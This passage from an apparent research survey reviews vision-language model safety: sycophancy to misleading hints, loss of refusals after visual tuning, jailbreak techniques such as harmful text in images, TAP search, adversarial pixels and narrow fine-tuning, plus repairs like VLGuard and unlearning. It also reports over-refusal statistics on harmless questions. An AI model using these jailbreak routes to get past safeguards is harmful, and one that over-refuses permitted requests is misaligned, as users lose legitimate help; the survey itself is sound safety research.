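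*Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (2025) found the same side effect in vision-language models. Plain supervised fine-tuning made the models much less likely to give in to wrong opinions, but also much less likely to accept correct ones. The paper concludes that fine-tuning had simply made the models more stubborn. Fine-tuning also hurt performance on questions that came with no user opinion, which Dang and colleagues did not see. An alternative method, sycophantic reflective tuning, made the models harder to mislead while preserving some of their willingness to accept correct opinions.

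The trade-off may be avoidable. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) tests text-only language models under six conditions, one of which combines a wrong claim from the user with information that should change the model's original answer. A model that ignores both fails this condition. The paper's method, which requires no training, uses the model's own judgments to find the relevant words, then weakens its attention to pressure and strengthens its attention to information. With this method, models followed pressure 18.8 percentage points less often than with the best alternative, and updated correctly in the combined condition 5.5 points more often.

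### Sycophancy and untrained kinds of pressure

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. For images, *PENDULUM* (2025) defines it as contradicting what the picture shows in order to agree with the user's stated belief.

MUB measures something broader, since most of its hints aren't presented as the user's opinion. Dang and colleagues tried a range of wordings at the low level, and hints presented as the user's answer were among the weakest. They overturned roughly 40% of right answers, compared with nearly 60% for the most effective wording. The models also changed right answers in response to plain assertions, so a wish to please the user can't be the whole explanation.

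Seeing the image made models somewhat harder to mislead. Without it, the misleading rate rose from about 47% to 67% at the low level and from 69% to 78% at the medium level. This comparison probably overstates the image's effect, because some correct answers given without an image are lucky guesses, and models probably abandon guesses more easily.

Besides giving explicit or implicit hints, a user can pressure a model by claiming authority or by repeating a claim until the model gives in. Mohsin (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, trained five text-only models on questions with and without pressure, at three levels of claimed authority and with evidence on opposing sides. The training rewarded resistance to pressure separately from attention to evidence. It reduced sycophancy by up to 17 points on a test where the prompt suggests an answer in advance, a form of pressure the training didn't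 include.

This is better evidence of transfer than the SEED-Bench result, because the kind of pressure was new. But 17 points is the best case, and without the starting rate we can't calculate what share of failures the tuning removed. The models were also text-only, so they didn't have to weigh a user's claim against a picture. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025), which also tested text-only models, reports that its tuning carried over to a second set of science questions. Like the SEED-Bench result, this shows transfer to new questions, which is easier than transfer to new kinds of pressure.

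Research on the internals of language models suggests why training against one kind of pressure might transfer weakly to another. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed forms of sycophancy across 948 situations. The responses looked so similar that a classifier given only the text identified the form just 57.8% of the time. Inside the model, however, the three forms were perfectly separable from the fourteenth layer onward and relied on different attention circuitry. If explicit and implicit hints also work through different circuitry, training against one could have little effect on the other. This is speculation, because the study covered social pressure in text and did not compare these two kinds of hint.

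When a vision-language model gives in to a wrong hint, its final answer also doesn't show whether it changed its reading of the image or read the image correctly and deferred to the user anyway. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) points out that earlier studies measured only final answers. It examines the written reasoning as well, recording separately when a model takes up the user's suggested answer and when its description of the image changes. Training a model to look more carefully would do little if it already reads the image correctly and defers anyway. The paper also cites evidence that fine-tuning on medical data can make models change their answers more often under pressure, so tuning for a specialist task can unintentionally weaken a model's resistance.

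## Adding vision to a safety-trained language model, and repairing the damage

Developers usually build a vision-language model from a safety-tuned language model. They then train it on images paired with instructions and answers, a step called visual instruction tuning. Most of this data has nothing to do with safety, but training on it changes weights that refusals depend on, which can unintentionally make the model less safe.

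### What the language model loses

*Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues, 2024) compared three vision-language models with the language models inside them: LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna 13B, Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat 7B, and InternLM-XComposer2 with InternLM2-Chat 7B. The researchers asked each model 40 harmful questions, first plainly and then with each of four jailbreak prompts, which are texts added to get around a model's refusals. They gave the vision-language models every prompt twice, once with a relevant photograph and once with a blank white image. They labelled all 1,800 responses by hand.

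All three vision-language models gave harmful answers more often than the language models they were built on. The paper reports that LLaVA's rate was 27.5% higher than Vicuna's with jailbreak prompts and 6% higher without them. If these are percentage points, the first difference is 44 answers out of 160 and the second is only two or three out of 40, so there is little evidence that LLaVA is less safe on plain questions. The labels are also a little uncertain, since agreement between the annotators on a sample of 100 responses was 0.674, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

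With jailbreak prompts, the blank image led to more harmful answers than the relevant photograph, so the picture's content can't explain the loss. Pantazopoulos and colleagues think the models forgot how to handle such prompts while learning to use images, but they didn't test this.

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, compared each language model with the vision-language model built on it, giving both the same text and no images. They used 500 harmful instructions from AdvBench, with and without an added line that pushes the model to comply. They also used 200 harmful questions from XSTest and 250 harmless ones that sound harmful, such as how to kill a computer process.

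| 2024, % not refused | Vicuna 7B | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 7B, cleaned data | Vicuna 13B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | LLaVA-1.5 13B, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, plain | 3.3 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| AdvBench, with pressure to comply | 69.4 | 78.3 | 73.3 | 49.8 | 74.2 | 63.5 |
| XSTest, harmful | 9.5 | 26.5 | 22.5 | 5.5 | 10.0 | 6.5 |
| XSTest, harmless | 74.0 | 91.2 | 83.1 | 75.2 | 85.2 | 83.2 |

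The vision-language models refused less often than the language models they were built on in every test. MiniGPT-v2 had a larger drop in refusals on plain instructions. It failed to refuse 19% of them, while Llama 2, its underlying language model, refused them all. But the last row shows that visual training also reduced over-refusal, so the models became more willing to answer in general, whether or not a question was harmful.

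The table counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a failure. Zong and colleagues also scored the responses with Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and some of the gaps between LLaVA and Vicuna disappeared. Under pressure to comply, LLaVA 7B gave unsafe answers 81.2% of the time and Vicuna 7B 81.0%. On harmful XSTest questions, the rate was 1% for both 13B models. Other gaps remained, such as the one under pressure between Vicuna 13B at 65.4% and LLaVA 13B at 82.1%, so the loss of safety is real, but its measured size depends a good deal on how responses are scored.

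### Harmful training data or forgetting?

Zong and colleagues found harmful items in LLaVA's visual training data. Llama Guard flagged 247 examples, including sexual material, insults to religions and jailbreak prompts. Language models had written much of the data, which is probably how these items got in.

Zong and colleagues removed the items that Llama Guard had flagged as harmful and trained LLaVA again. This reversed between 21% and 78% of the increase in failures, depending on the model and the test. They attribute the rest to forgetting, in which training on ordinary image tasks weakens refusals because it no longer reinforces them. That is plausible, but the group acknowledges that Llama Guard also misses harmful items, so some of the remaining increase may come from examples it failed to flag.

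LLaVA also lost more safety on the original data when it was trained with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, but the two methods gave similar results on the cleaned data. LoRA takes less compute than full fine-tuning. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Zong and colleagues suspect that a model trained with LoRA learns more readily from a few bad examples.

### Moving the danger from text to image

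These comparisons tested models with and without visual training, whereas *Text2VLM* (Downer, Craven and colleagues, 2025) kept the model the same and changed the input. Its program turns a text-only safety question into an image-and-text pair, where the image carries the harmful content and the typed text reveals little of it.

Downer and colleagues tested two sizes each of LLaVA-1.6 and VILA-1.5, both from 2024, on requests for help with cyberattacks, misuse of a code interpreter, hate speech and harmful medical advice. All four models refused less often when the harmful content was in the image. The drop was largest on MedSafetyBench, the medical set, where the models had refused typed requests fairly often. They refused few typed requests on the other sets, so those refusal rates had little room to fall. The paper charts the refusal rates for each model but gives no figures in the text,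 so the pattern is easier to compare than the size of the drops.

The medical result is therefore the only strong evidence here that safety on text did not carry over to images. A low refusal rate in both formats could mean that the language model never learned to refuse such requests, or that visual training erased what it had learned. Downer and colleagues didn't test the language models on their own, so Text2VLM can't show which explanation is correct.

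Many of the image versions were also hard for the models to read, especially for the smaller VILA. The group therefore compared refusals only on inputs that a model understood, defined as those it either refused or answered relevantly. This is sensible, but it means the typed and image versions were compared on different sets of questions. If the models mostly understood the simpler images, and simpler requests are easier or harder to refuse, the comparison is biased by an unknown amount.

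The conversion had flaws that probably made the gap look smaller. When a person checked 80 converted prompts, a quarter still had some harmful content in the typed part, which the model could have learned to refuse from text training. The program also shortened prompts of more than 200 characters, so their wording changed along with their format. The medical example printed in the paper is short enough to avoid this. A human check found that 93% of the refusal labels were correct.

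Downer and colleagues didn't test any closed models. They expect the leading ones to understand the images much better, but that wouldn't show whether those models would refuse.

### Fine-tuning on a narrow task

Adapting a finished vision-language model to a new task can make it less safe again. Earlier work on text-only models found that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, looked for the same effect in Gemma 3 4B, a small model released by Google in 2025. Although the title refers to agents, the model only answered questions in these tests and took no actions.

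They trained it with LoRA on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racist answers. They then tested it on 250 everyday questions about unrelated images and 150 text-only questions on general subjects. The model answered each question three times, and another model scored each answer for misalignment from 0 (none) to 100 (extreme). The reported figure is the average of each question's worst score.

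| February 2026, average worst-of-three score | Image and text | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Small LoRA (rank 8) | 39.1 | 1.2 |
| Larger LoRA (rank 128) | 70.7 | 41.2 |

Before this training, the model scored 1.4 on the image questions. At the lowest rank, where LoRA adds the fewest weights, the model gave plainly bad answers about images, but a text-only test would have shown almost no problems. Averaging the three scores instead of taking the worst lowers the figures (from 70.7 to 55.2 on images at rank 128), but the gap between images and text remains at every rank.

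Text-only tests understated the damage to this model, but it's less clear that they would do so in general. All of the harmful training examples contained an image, so the image questions resembled the training data more than the text questions did. The image and text questions also differed in content. A fairer test would be to train one copy of the model on harmful text and another on harmful image-and-text pairs, then give both the same questions in both formats.

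Some of the gap between the two columns may also come from the scoring. The judge was told to count misdescribing the image as a sign of misalignment, and the model can only make that mistake when there is an image. In one example, the tuned model described a skydiving scene that had nothing to do with the picture, and the judge gave it 95. This suggests that the training had damaged the model's ability to read images as well as its values.

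Gulati and Raval also varied the share of harmful examples. With only 10% harmful data, the score was 39.12 ± 1.51, the same figure they report for rank 8 with entirely harmful data. Two different experiments are unlikely to produce the same score and margin of error to two decimal places, so one of these figures may be a copying error.

Two attempts at repair helped but left much of the damage. Further training on about 2,000 safe examples from an unrelated subject lowered the image score from 70.7 to 40.8, undoing 43% of the increase. The other method, steering, adjusts the model's internal activations while it answers, without changing its weights. It takes the average difference between the damaged model's activations and the original's, and subtracts a multiple of it. At best, steering lowered the score to 50.4, and it stopped helping when applied too strongly at one layer.

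### Repairing the damage with VLGuard

Zong and colleagues got much better results, though on a milder problem, with data written to teach refusal. Their data set, VLGuard, has 2,000 training images, about half of them harmful. The images come from collections of private photographs, memes, dangerous objects and misleading advertisements. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model at the time, sorted them and wrote the text. Each harmful image has one instruction, with a refusal that explains the problem. Each harmless image has two instructions, a harmless one with an answer and a harmful one with a refusal. The danger is usually clear from either the image or the instruction alone. The next section covers how well the tuning works when it is clear from neither.

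Developers can mix the data into the ordinary visual training data, where it made up 0.3% of LLaVA's total, or they can train a finished model on it along with 5,000 ordinary examples. Training the finished LLaVA-1.5 7B this way took less than an hour on two A100 graphics processors.

The table gives the share of harmful inputs on which the model failed, so lower is better. FigStep presents harmful requests as images of text. TAP uses another language model to search for wordings that get past refusals. For altered pixels, the figure is instead the share of outputs that a toxicity detector flagged.

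| LLaVA-1.5 7B, 2024 | Before, % | VLGuard applied afterwards, % | Share of failures removed | VLGuard mixed in, % | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard test: harmful instruction | 87.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| VLGuard test: harmful image | 72.6 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| FigStep | 90.4 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| AdvBench, with pressure to comply | 78.3 | 13.1 | 0.83 | 10.6 | 0.86 |
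| TAP | 62.0 | 34.0 | 0.45 | 20.0 | 0.68 |
| Altered pixels | 49.1 | 37.9 | 0.23 | 41.5 | 0.15 |

Since the tuning removed nearly all failures on VLGuard's own test, the shares in the lower rows are almost the same as transfer ratios, and they range from 1 for FigStep down to about 0.2 for altered pixels. Transfer was best for attacks with a fixed form and much weaker for attacks built by searching for a weakness in the particular model.

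Without an attack, tuning afterwards cut toxic outputs from 39.0% to 15.2%, but an image with pixels altered to target the tuned model brought the rate back up to 37.9%. The TAP result may also overstate the benefit of tuning, because Zong and colleagues limited the depth of the search to save computing time.

The perfect score on FigStep is hard to interpret. FigStep's images all look alike, and the group didn't test harmless images that resemble them, such as the cake instructions in DUAL-Bench. The tuned model's training data also included some writing in images, since memes and advertisements make up 800 of the 2,000 training images.

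Scores on VLGuard's own test have a similar problem, because GPT-4V decided which images were harmful. One of the researchers judged 100 items without seeing GPT-4V's labels, and disagreed with 19 of them. Of the 50 items GPT-4V called unsafe, the researcher considered eight safe. If the test images have the same error rate, a model that refuses almost every "harmful" image is refusing quite a few harmless ones.

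The tuning carried over to a new subject. Zong and colleagues tuned a model on 500 images with no privacy examples, and it still refused every privacy-related image in the harmful part of the test. This is encouraging for a developer who can't list every possible harm, but the test images and instructions came from the same process as the training data.

### The cost in over-refusal

The title's claim of "(almost) no cost" rests mainly on tests of general ability. Across two language and two image benchmarks, LLaVA-1.5 7B averaged 55.2 before tuning and 56.5 with VLGuard mixed in. People comparing answers to harmless questions chose the tuned models' answers 42% to 55% of the time, but with only 30 questions per model, this comparison could easily miss a moderate decline.

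On XSTest, however, LLaVA-1.5 7B refused about twice as many harmless questions after tuning. It answered 91.2% of them before tuning, 82.4% with VLGuard mixed in and 80.8% with VLGuard applied afterwards. Vicuna, the language model LLaVA started from, answered about 74%, so the tuning restored only part of the caution that visual training had removed.

Without the 5,000 ordinary examples, the model tuned on VLGuard answered only 41.6% of the harmless XSTest questions. Its average on the two image benchmarks hardly changed (61.4 before tuning, 61.6 after), so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the problem. Text-only ordinary examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, restored the XSTest figure just as well.

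### When a refusal depends on one word

*Safety Mirage*, first published in March 2025, raises the more serious objection that refusals may depend on incidental words. In VLGuard, one word begins more than 80% of the harmless instructions, and another begins only harmful ones.

To test this, the researchers reworded questions, without changing their meaning, so that they began with the word tied to the opposite response. They reworded each harmful question three ways and each harmless question one way. A harmful question counted as a failure if the model gave an unsafe answer to any of its three rewordings.

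| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Harmful questions answered, original wording, % | Harmful questions answered, reworded, % | Harmless questions refused, original wording, % | Harmless questions refused, reworded, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 64.3 | 90.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| VLGuard mixed in | 0.2 | 55.0 | 4.5 | 91.8 |
| VLGuard applied afterwards | 0.2 | 46.8 | 2.7 | 90.8 |
| Unlearning with NPO | 2.5 | 12.9 | 2.5 | 11.7 |
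| Unlearning with RMU | 1.3 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 7.6 |

Changing a question's opening word undid much of VLGuard's effect. The tuned models had almost always refused the harmful questions and answered the harmless ones. After the change, they answered about half of the harmful questions and refused nine in ten of the harmless ones. Larger models did no better. With VLGuard applied after its original training, LLaVA-1.5 13B answered 69% of the reworded harmful questions.

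Allowing three attempts makes the result for harmful questions look worse; with one rewording, the tuned 7B models answered about a quarter of them. Rewording also made the untuned model more compliant, so the right baseline is its 90.3% compliance rate on reworded questions. Against that baseline, tuning still removed 39% of the failures when mixed in and 48% when applied afterwards. Since tuning removed nearly all failures on the original wording, the transfer ratios are about 0.39 and 0.48. "Mirage" is therefore too strong, but the ratios are low for questions whose meaning hadn't changed.

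Several other results support the explanation about words. Requests reworded without the particular opening word almost never got past the tuned model. Hiding the word tied to answering made the model more likely to refuse, and hiding the word tied to refusal made it less likely to.

The best evidence comes from a second data set, SPA-VL, where the most common opening word is the same but appears with both harmful and harmless responses. In a model trained on SPA-VL with reinforcement learning from preferences, that word had the reverse effect, raising refusals of harmless questions from about 39% to 79%. The effect must come from the training data, since the same word made one model comply more often and another refuse more often. Learning from preferences therefore doesn't prevent such shortcuts.

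The shortcut also weakened protection against harmful requests shown as images. Both VLGuard-tuned models had a 0% failure rate on FigStep, but changing the typed question raised it to 20% with VLGuard mixed in and 28% with it applied afterwards. The untuned model failed on 86%. Most of the protection survived, but refusals that should have depended on the image depended partly on the wording of the typed question.

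LLaVA-1.5 7B also over-refused questions that hadn't been reworded. It refused 15% of SPA-VL's original harmless questions before tuning and between 60% and 69% after tuning on VLGuard. It refused less than 5% of VLGuard's own harmless questions, so a developer who tested only on data from the same source as the tuning data would have concluded that over-refusal was rare.

### Unlearning instead of refusing

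As a remedy, *Safety Mirage* proposes machine unlearning, which tries to remove a model's ability to produce harmful content without teaching it a fixed refusal. The paper adapts two unlearning methods from text-only models.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) resembles DPO with only the worse response. With r now measured on the harmful material, the loss is

L = −(2/β) log σ(−β r),

which falls as the material becomes less probable than it was at the start. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activations instead. Its loss is

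L = ‖M(x) − c·v‖²,

where M(x) is the model's representation of a harmful input in some of its early layers, v is a random vector and c sets its length. Training pushes the representation towards a random direction, so later layers get nothing useful to work with. In both methods, additional terms train the model on harmless examples to preserve its normal abilities.

Unlearning did slightly worse than VLGuard tuning on the original harmful questions but far better on the reworded ones. The untuned model's failure rate was 90.3%. NPO removed 86% of those failures and RMU removed 89%, giving transfer ratios of about 0.9. Accuracy on VQAv2, a standard set of image questions, fell from 78.5% to 77.3% with NPO and 77.0% with RMU.

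But much of this safety came from irrelevant answers rather than refusals. After RMU, 94% of responses to harmful questions were irrelevant, the judge's label for vague, badly written or nonsensical answers, and only 5% were refusals. After NPO, about half were refusals and half were irrelevant. An irrelevant answer does no direct harm, but it doesn't warn somebody who asks about a danger without recognising it.

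It also makes the over-refusal figures hard to compare, because they count only refusals. If a model trained with RMU treats a harmless question as harmful, it will probably give an irrelevant answer, which isn't counted. The share of harmless questions that the model fails to answer properly could therefore be well above the 7.6% in the table. The small fall in VQAv2 accuracy suggests that ordinary questions are mostly unaffected, but they aren't the ones most likely to trigger the problem. The researchers could have checked whether answers to the reworded harmless questions were relevant, as they did for the harmful ones.

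Unlearning still needs labels. It doesn't require example refusals for the model to copy, but someone has to separate the harmful examples from the harmless ones, and the opening words still differ between those groups. A model could learn to scramble its representation whenever it sees a particular word. The smaller changes after rewording suggest that this happens much less than with VLGuard tuning, though refusals of harmless questions still rose from 1.3% to 7.6% with RMU.

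The researchers also tried a string of characters optimised by computer to make the model comply. It raised the tuned models' failure rates only to 4–6% with VLGuard and 2–4% with unlearning. They had optimised the string on the untuned model, using one harmful image and question, so the result doesn't show how the tuned models would handle an attack designed for them.

The models tested in *Safety Mirage* were more than two years old when the paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. Newer models train on far more varied safety data, which may make shortcuts based on a single opening word less common. None of the methods in the paper's main comparison uses the most direct remedy, which is to rewrite the training questions so that harmful and harmless ones begin with the same words equally often. If the shortcut explanation is right, VLGuard tuning on such data should hold up much better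 when questions are reworded, and the models would still learn to refuse rather than answer with nonsense.

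## Text-only safety tuning and benchmarks whose text gives the danger away

VLGuard needed 2,000 training images with written instructions and responses. Collections of harmful text requests already exist and are much larger, so tuning on text alone would save developers a lot of work if it protected a vision-language model just as well. *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (Chakraborty, Shayegani et al., 2024) argues that it does, because every input ends up in the language model, whatever its original form. On this reasoning, a language model that no longer produces harmful text should stay harmless when a request comes with a picture.

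### Unlearning from text alone

Chakraborty and colleagues tuned the 7B versions of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6. They trained only LoRA weights in the language model and left the encoder and the connecting layer unchanged. The harmful examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of questions and answers about dangerous subjects. The ordinary examples came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

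The loss has three terms:

L = −0.5 · ℓ(x_h, y_h) + ℓ(x_h, y_r) + KL( p₀(x_n) ‖ p(x_n) ).

Here ℓ(x, y) is the negative log-probability of response y to question x, so it is large when the response is improbable. Minimizing L makes the harmful answer y_h less probable and a refusal y_r, such as "I cannot assist with this", more probable. The last term measures how far the model's output on an ordinary question x_n has moved from the original model's, so minimizing L also keeps that distance small.

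Only the first term is strictly unlearning. The second is ordinary refusal training, which the group added to keep the responses meaningful. That probably explains why these models refused in words, whereas the RMU models in *Safety Mirage* mostly gave irrelevant answers.

The group tested the models on held-out text questions and on two sets of image-and-text attacks, Jailbreak in Pieces and miniJailbreakV (a subset of JailbreakV). For comparison, they also tuned the models on image-and-text data. The table gives the share of responses that Llama Guard marked as unsafe.

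| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 2024 | Harmful text, % unsafe | Jailbreak in Pieces, % unsafe | miniJailbreakV, % unsafe | Training time, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 16.2 | 75.7 | 37.5 | – |
| Unlearning on text | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Unlearning on FigStep | 11.1 | 28.5 | 21.0 | 14.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on FigStep | 15.1 | 61.1 | 38.2 | 13.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on JailbreakV | 9.8 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 14.3 |

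Unlearning on text removed 63% of the failures on text, 90% on Jailbreak in Pieces and 95% on miniJailbreakV. The transfer ratios are therefore about 1.4 and 1.5, so the tuning helped more on inputs with images than on the text it was trained on. The low starting rate on text inflates these ratios. When the group counted every response without a stock refusal phrase as a failure, the tuning removed 91% to 93% of failures on all three sets, and the ratios were close to 1. By either count, transfer looks complete. The results for LLaVA-1.6 are similar.

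Three volunteers who didn't know which model had written which response also found that text unlearning cut harmful responses, from 92% to 8% on Jailbreak in Pieces and from 54% to 6% on FigStep. Each volunteer rated only 252 responses across five versions of the model and three test sets, or about 17 for each version on each test set if they were spread evenly. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but drops this large are unlikely to be chance.

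The paper also claims that the tuning preserved the models' usefulness. Accuracy on VQAv2 stayed nearly the same, at 68.2% before and 68.5% after. But the third term of the loss was also meant to preserve performance on questions like those in TruthfulQA. On held-out TruthfulQA questions, where a separate model scored how much people would like each answer, LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 0.49 to 0.31, while LLaVA-1.6's barely changed, from 1.25 to 1.20.

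### A narrow set of images to beat

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that adding images to unlearning brings no benefit and takes about six times as long. The time difference is clear enough, but the safety comparison is biased against images because the only image data they used for unlearning was FigStep, a small set with a single format, while the text dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, covers a broad range of harms.

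The breadth of the training data seems to matter a lot. Supervised fine-tuning on FigStep barely reduced LLaVA-1.5's unsafe responses on miniJailbreakV, whereas the same method on the more varied JailbreakV brought them down to 6.8%. The paper says that poor coverage probably held back the version trained on images. Unlearning on JailbreakV would have been the natural test, but the paper doesn't include it. The results show that broad text data beats narrow image data, which is useful for developers who have broad text data, but they don't show that images add nothing.

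It is still surprising that a model tuned only on text did better on miniJailbreakV than one fine-tuned on other examples from JailbreakV. Either the language model had learned something general about harm, or the test didn't require it to use the images.

### Visual leakage

*VLSBench*, which Hu and colleagues published in 2024 and revised in 2025, argues for the second explanation. It says existing safety benchmarks have visual leakage, meaning that the text reveals the danger in the image, so a model can refuse based on the text alone. The paper gives JailbreakV as a typical example. This raises doubts about Chakraborty and colleagues' results, because miniJailbreakV is drawn from JailbreakV.

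Leakage can be written as a proportion. Let H(m, q) be 1 if answering question q about image m would be harmful, and 0 otherwise. Let H(q) be 1 if the question is recognisably harmful without the image. The leakage of a benchmark with pairs (mᵢ, qᵢ) is then

Σᵢ H(mᵢ, qᵢ) · H(qᵢ) / Σᵢ H(mᵢ, qᵢ),

the share of harmful pairs whose text would be enough for a refusal. At 100%, the pictures could all be blank and a model that is safe on text would still get a perfect score.

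A question gives the danger away if its text alone would justify refusing. Naming something in the picture doesn't necessarily do that. "How do I clean this knife?" names the knife, but the answer is only dangerous if the picture adds something, such as a child holding it.

Leakage explains much of the success of text unlearning, but probably not all of it. Some requests in Jailbreak in Pieces reveal the danger in their text, such as one about getting the pictured objects onto a plane undetected. Others only ask the model to identify the objects in the picture and explain how to make them, which would be harmless if the picture showed a cake. When one such request came with a picture containing weapons, the model tuned on text must have used the image to recognize the danger, because it replied that the objects weren't suitable for a lesson in building explosive devices.

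FigStep doesn't fit the explanation well either. Its typed text is innocuous and the harmful request is written in the image, yet the volunteers found far fewer harmful responses on it after text unlearning. A model that can read writing in an image may treat it much like typed text, so that refusals carry over more easily to written words than to pictured objects. Or the tuned model may have become more likely to refuse any request for instructions. Chakraborty and colleagues didn't test it on harmless requests of this kind, such as how to make a cake, and VQAv2's short factual questions wouldn't reveal this sort of over-refusal.

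### Building pairs without leakage

Hu and colleagues used an automatic pipeline to build a benchmark that tests safety when the text doesn't reveal the danger. A language model first wrote harmful questions and descriptions of matching images, then rewrote each question so that its wording no longer revealed the danger. An image generator turned the descriptions into pictures, with repeated attempts when the first result didn't fit. The last step removed pairs in which the text and image didn't match or the combination wasn't harmful. The first version of the paper had about 2,400 pairs, and the revised version has 2,241.

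Rewriting the questions to remove one clue may introduce another. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about swapping the components of "this mechanical item", which is a firearm in the picture. People don't usually talk like that. If such vague phrases are common in the benchmark, a model could score well by treating them as a sign of danger, much as the models in *Safety Mirage* reacted to a question's first word. A check for leakage wouldn't catch this, because the question's text is harmless by any reasonable definition.

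### How much text tuning carries over

Hu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on text alone to train LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They then tested the models on VLSBench and an older benchmark, SafeBench. The training data was SafeRLHF, according to *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025), which borrows the set-up. This appears to be the same collection that Chakraborty and colleagues used for unlearning.

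Text tuning has no images of its own to serve as the familiar kind of input. SafeBench can stand in for it, on the assumption that a model can handle most of its pairs by reading the text. VLSBench is the unfamiliar kind. For LLaVA, the calculation goes

SafeBench: (96.40 − 50.61) / (100 − 50.61) = 0.93

VLSBench: (13.99 − 6.60) / (100 − 6.60) = 0.08

Transfer ratio: 0.08 / 0.93 ≈ 0.09.

| Text-only fine-tuning | SafeBench: safety rate before and after, % | Share of failures removed | VLSBench: safety rate before and after, % | Share of failures removed | Transfer ratio |
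|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.61 → 96.40 | 0.93 | 6.60 → 13.99 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87.20 → 98.80 | 0.91 | 13.77 → 67.42 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

For LLaVA, almost none of the benefit carried over. The model still responded unsafely to 86% of the pairs in VLSBench, though someone who tested it only on SafeBench would have thought the problem nearly solved. About two thirds of the benefit carried over for Qwen2-VL, which is a lot for training without images.

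Comparing raw gains would have led to the opposite conclusion, because Qwen2-VL gained 54 points on VLSBench but only about 12 on SafeBench, where it could gain at most 12.8.

The two benchmarks used different judges, so part of the gap between them could come from the judging. For example, one judge might count a warning as safe while the other counts only a refusal. But LLaVA's ratio would still be low, at about 0.17, even if a stricter judge on SafeBench had found that tuning removed only half as many failures as reported. The comparison between the two models on VLSBench isn't affected, because the same judge scored both.

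*One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) gives some independent support for partial transfer. It found that the effects of unlearning in one modality carry over only partly to the other, and more strongly from text to images than from images to text. This suggests that a developer who could apply unlearning to only one modality would do better to choose text.

### Tuning with images, and the larger effect of the base model

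Hu and colleagues also tuned both models on image-and-text pairs, with VLGuard among the training data. This raised the VLSBench score to 21.26% for LLaVA and 78.39% for Qwen2-VL.

| VLSBench, % safe | Before tuning | Text only | Image and text | Share of failures removed, text only | Share of failures removed, image and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.60 | 13.99 | 21.26 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
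| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.77 | 67.42 | 78.39 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Images helped both models, but Hu and colleagues' conclusion that training with images is needed when the text doesn't reveal the danger fits LLaVA better than Qwen2-VL. Training on text alone gave LLaVA half the improvement that training on image-and-text pairs did, and gave Qwen2-VL 83% of it. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of images, because the two datasets differed in subject, size and style. Chakraborty and colleagues compared broad text data with narrow image data, which may similarly have favored one or the other. A cleaner test would present the same requests both as text and as image-and-text pairs, and train one copy of the model on each version.

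The base model mattered far more than the tuning data. After text-only tuning, Qwen2-VL scored 53 points higher than LLaVA, whereas adding images to the tuning data raised the score by 7 points for one model and 11 for the other. The two models were only seven points apart on VLSBench before tuning, so their starting scores did not predict the later gap.

One explanation is that Qwen2-VL, the newer model, interprets images better. LLaVA-1.5 has a weaker image encoder and had much less training on images, so information about many of the dangers in VLSBench may never have reached the part of the model that had learned to refuse.

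Another possibility is that Qwen2-VL already had more safety training than LLaVA. Before the tuning, it scored 87% on SafeBench, against 51% for LLaVA. If so, a few thousand text examples could have made the model apply what it had already learned, rather than teaching it something new.

One possible explanation is that tuning made Qwen2-VL cautious about everything. VLSBench can't rule this out because it contains only harmful pairs. A model that refused two thirds of all questions at random would score about the same as Qwen2-VL. Tuning also lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability, which is some evidence of excess caution, though the VLGuard results showed that such tests are poor at detecting over-refusal.

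### A prompt that did better than tuning

Poor image perception does not easily explain LLaVA's result. On a subset of VLSBench, Hu and colleagues gave LLaVA a safety prompt, an instruction to watch for danger, and its safety rate reached 44.5%, higher than with any tuning method they tried on the model. If the subset was about as hard as the whole benchmark, the prompt removed around 41% of the failures, compared with 8% for text tuning and 16% for tuning with images.

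A prompt doesn't improve the encoder. If LLaVA really detected the danger in those extra cases, the encoder was already providing the necessary information, and the tuning had failed to make the model use it. The cautionary prompt in the MAD-Bench experiments may have worked the same way.

But the same missing controls make this result doubtful. A model told to look for danger may add a warning to everything, even a photograph of somebody watering plants, and would get full marks for it here. Running the prompt on a few hundred harmless pairs would have easily shown whether this happens. Without that test, the 44.5% can't be taken as evidence that prompting beats tuning, only that a prompt can easily produce a lot of caution that the tuning methods didn't.

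### Seeing the danger and not acting on it

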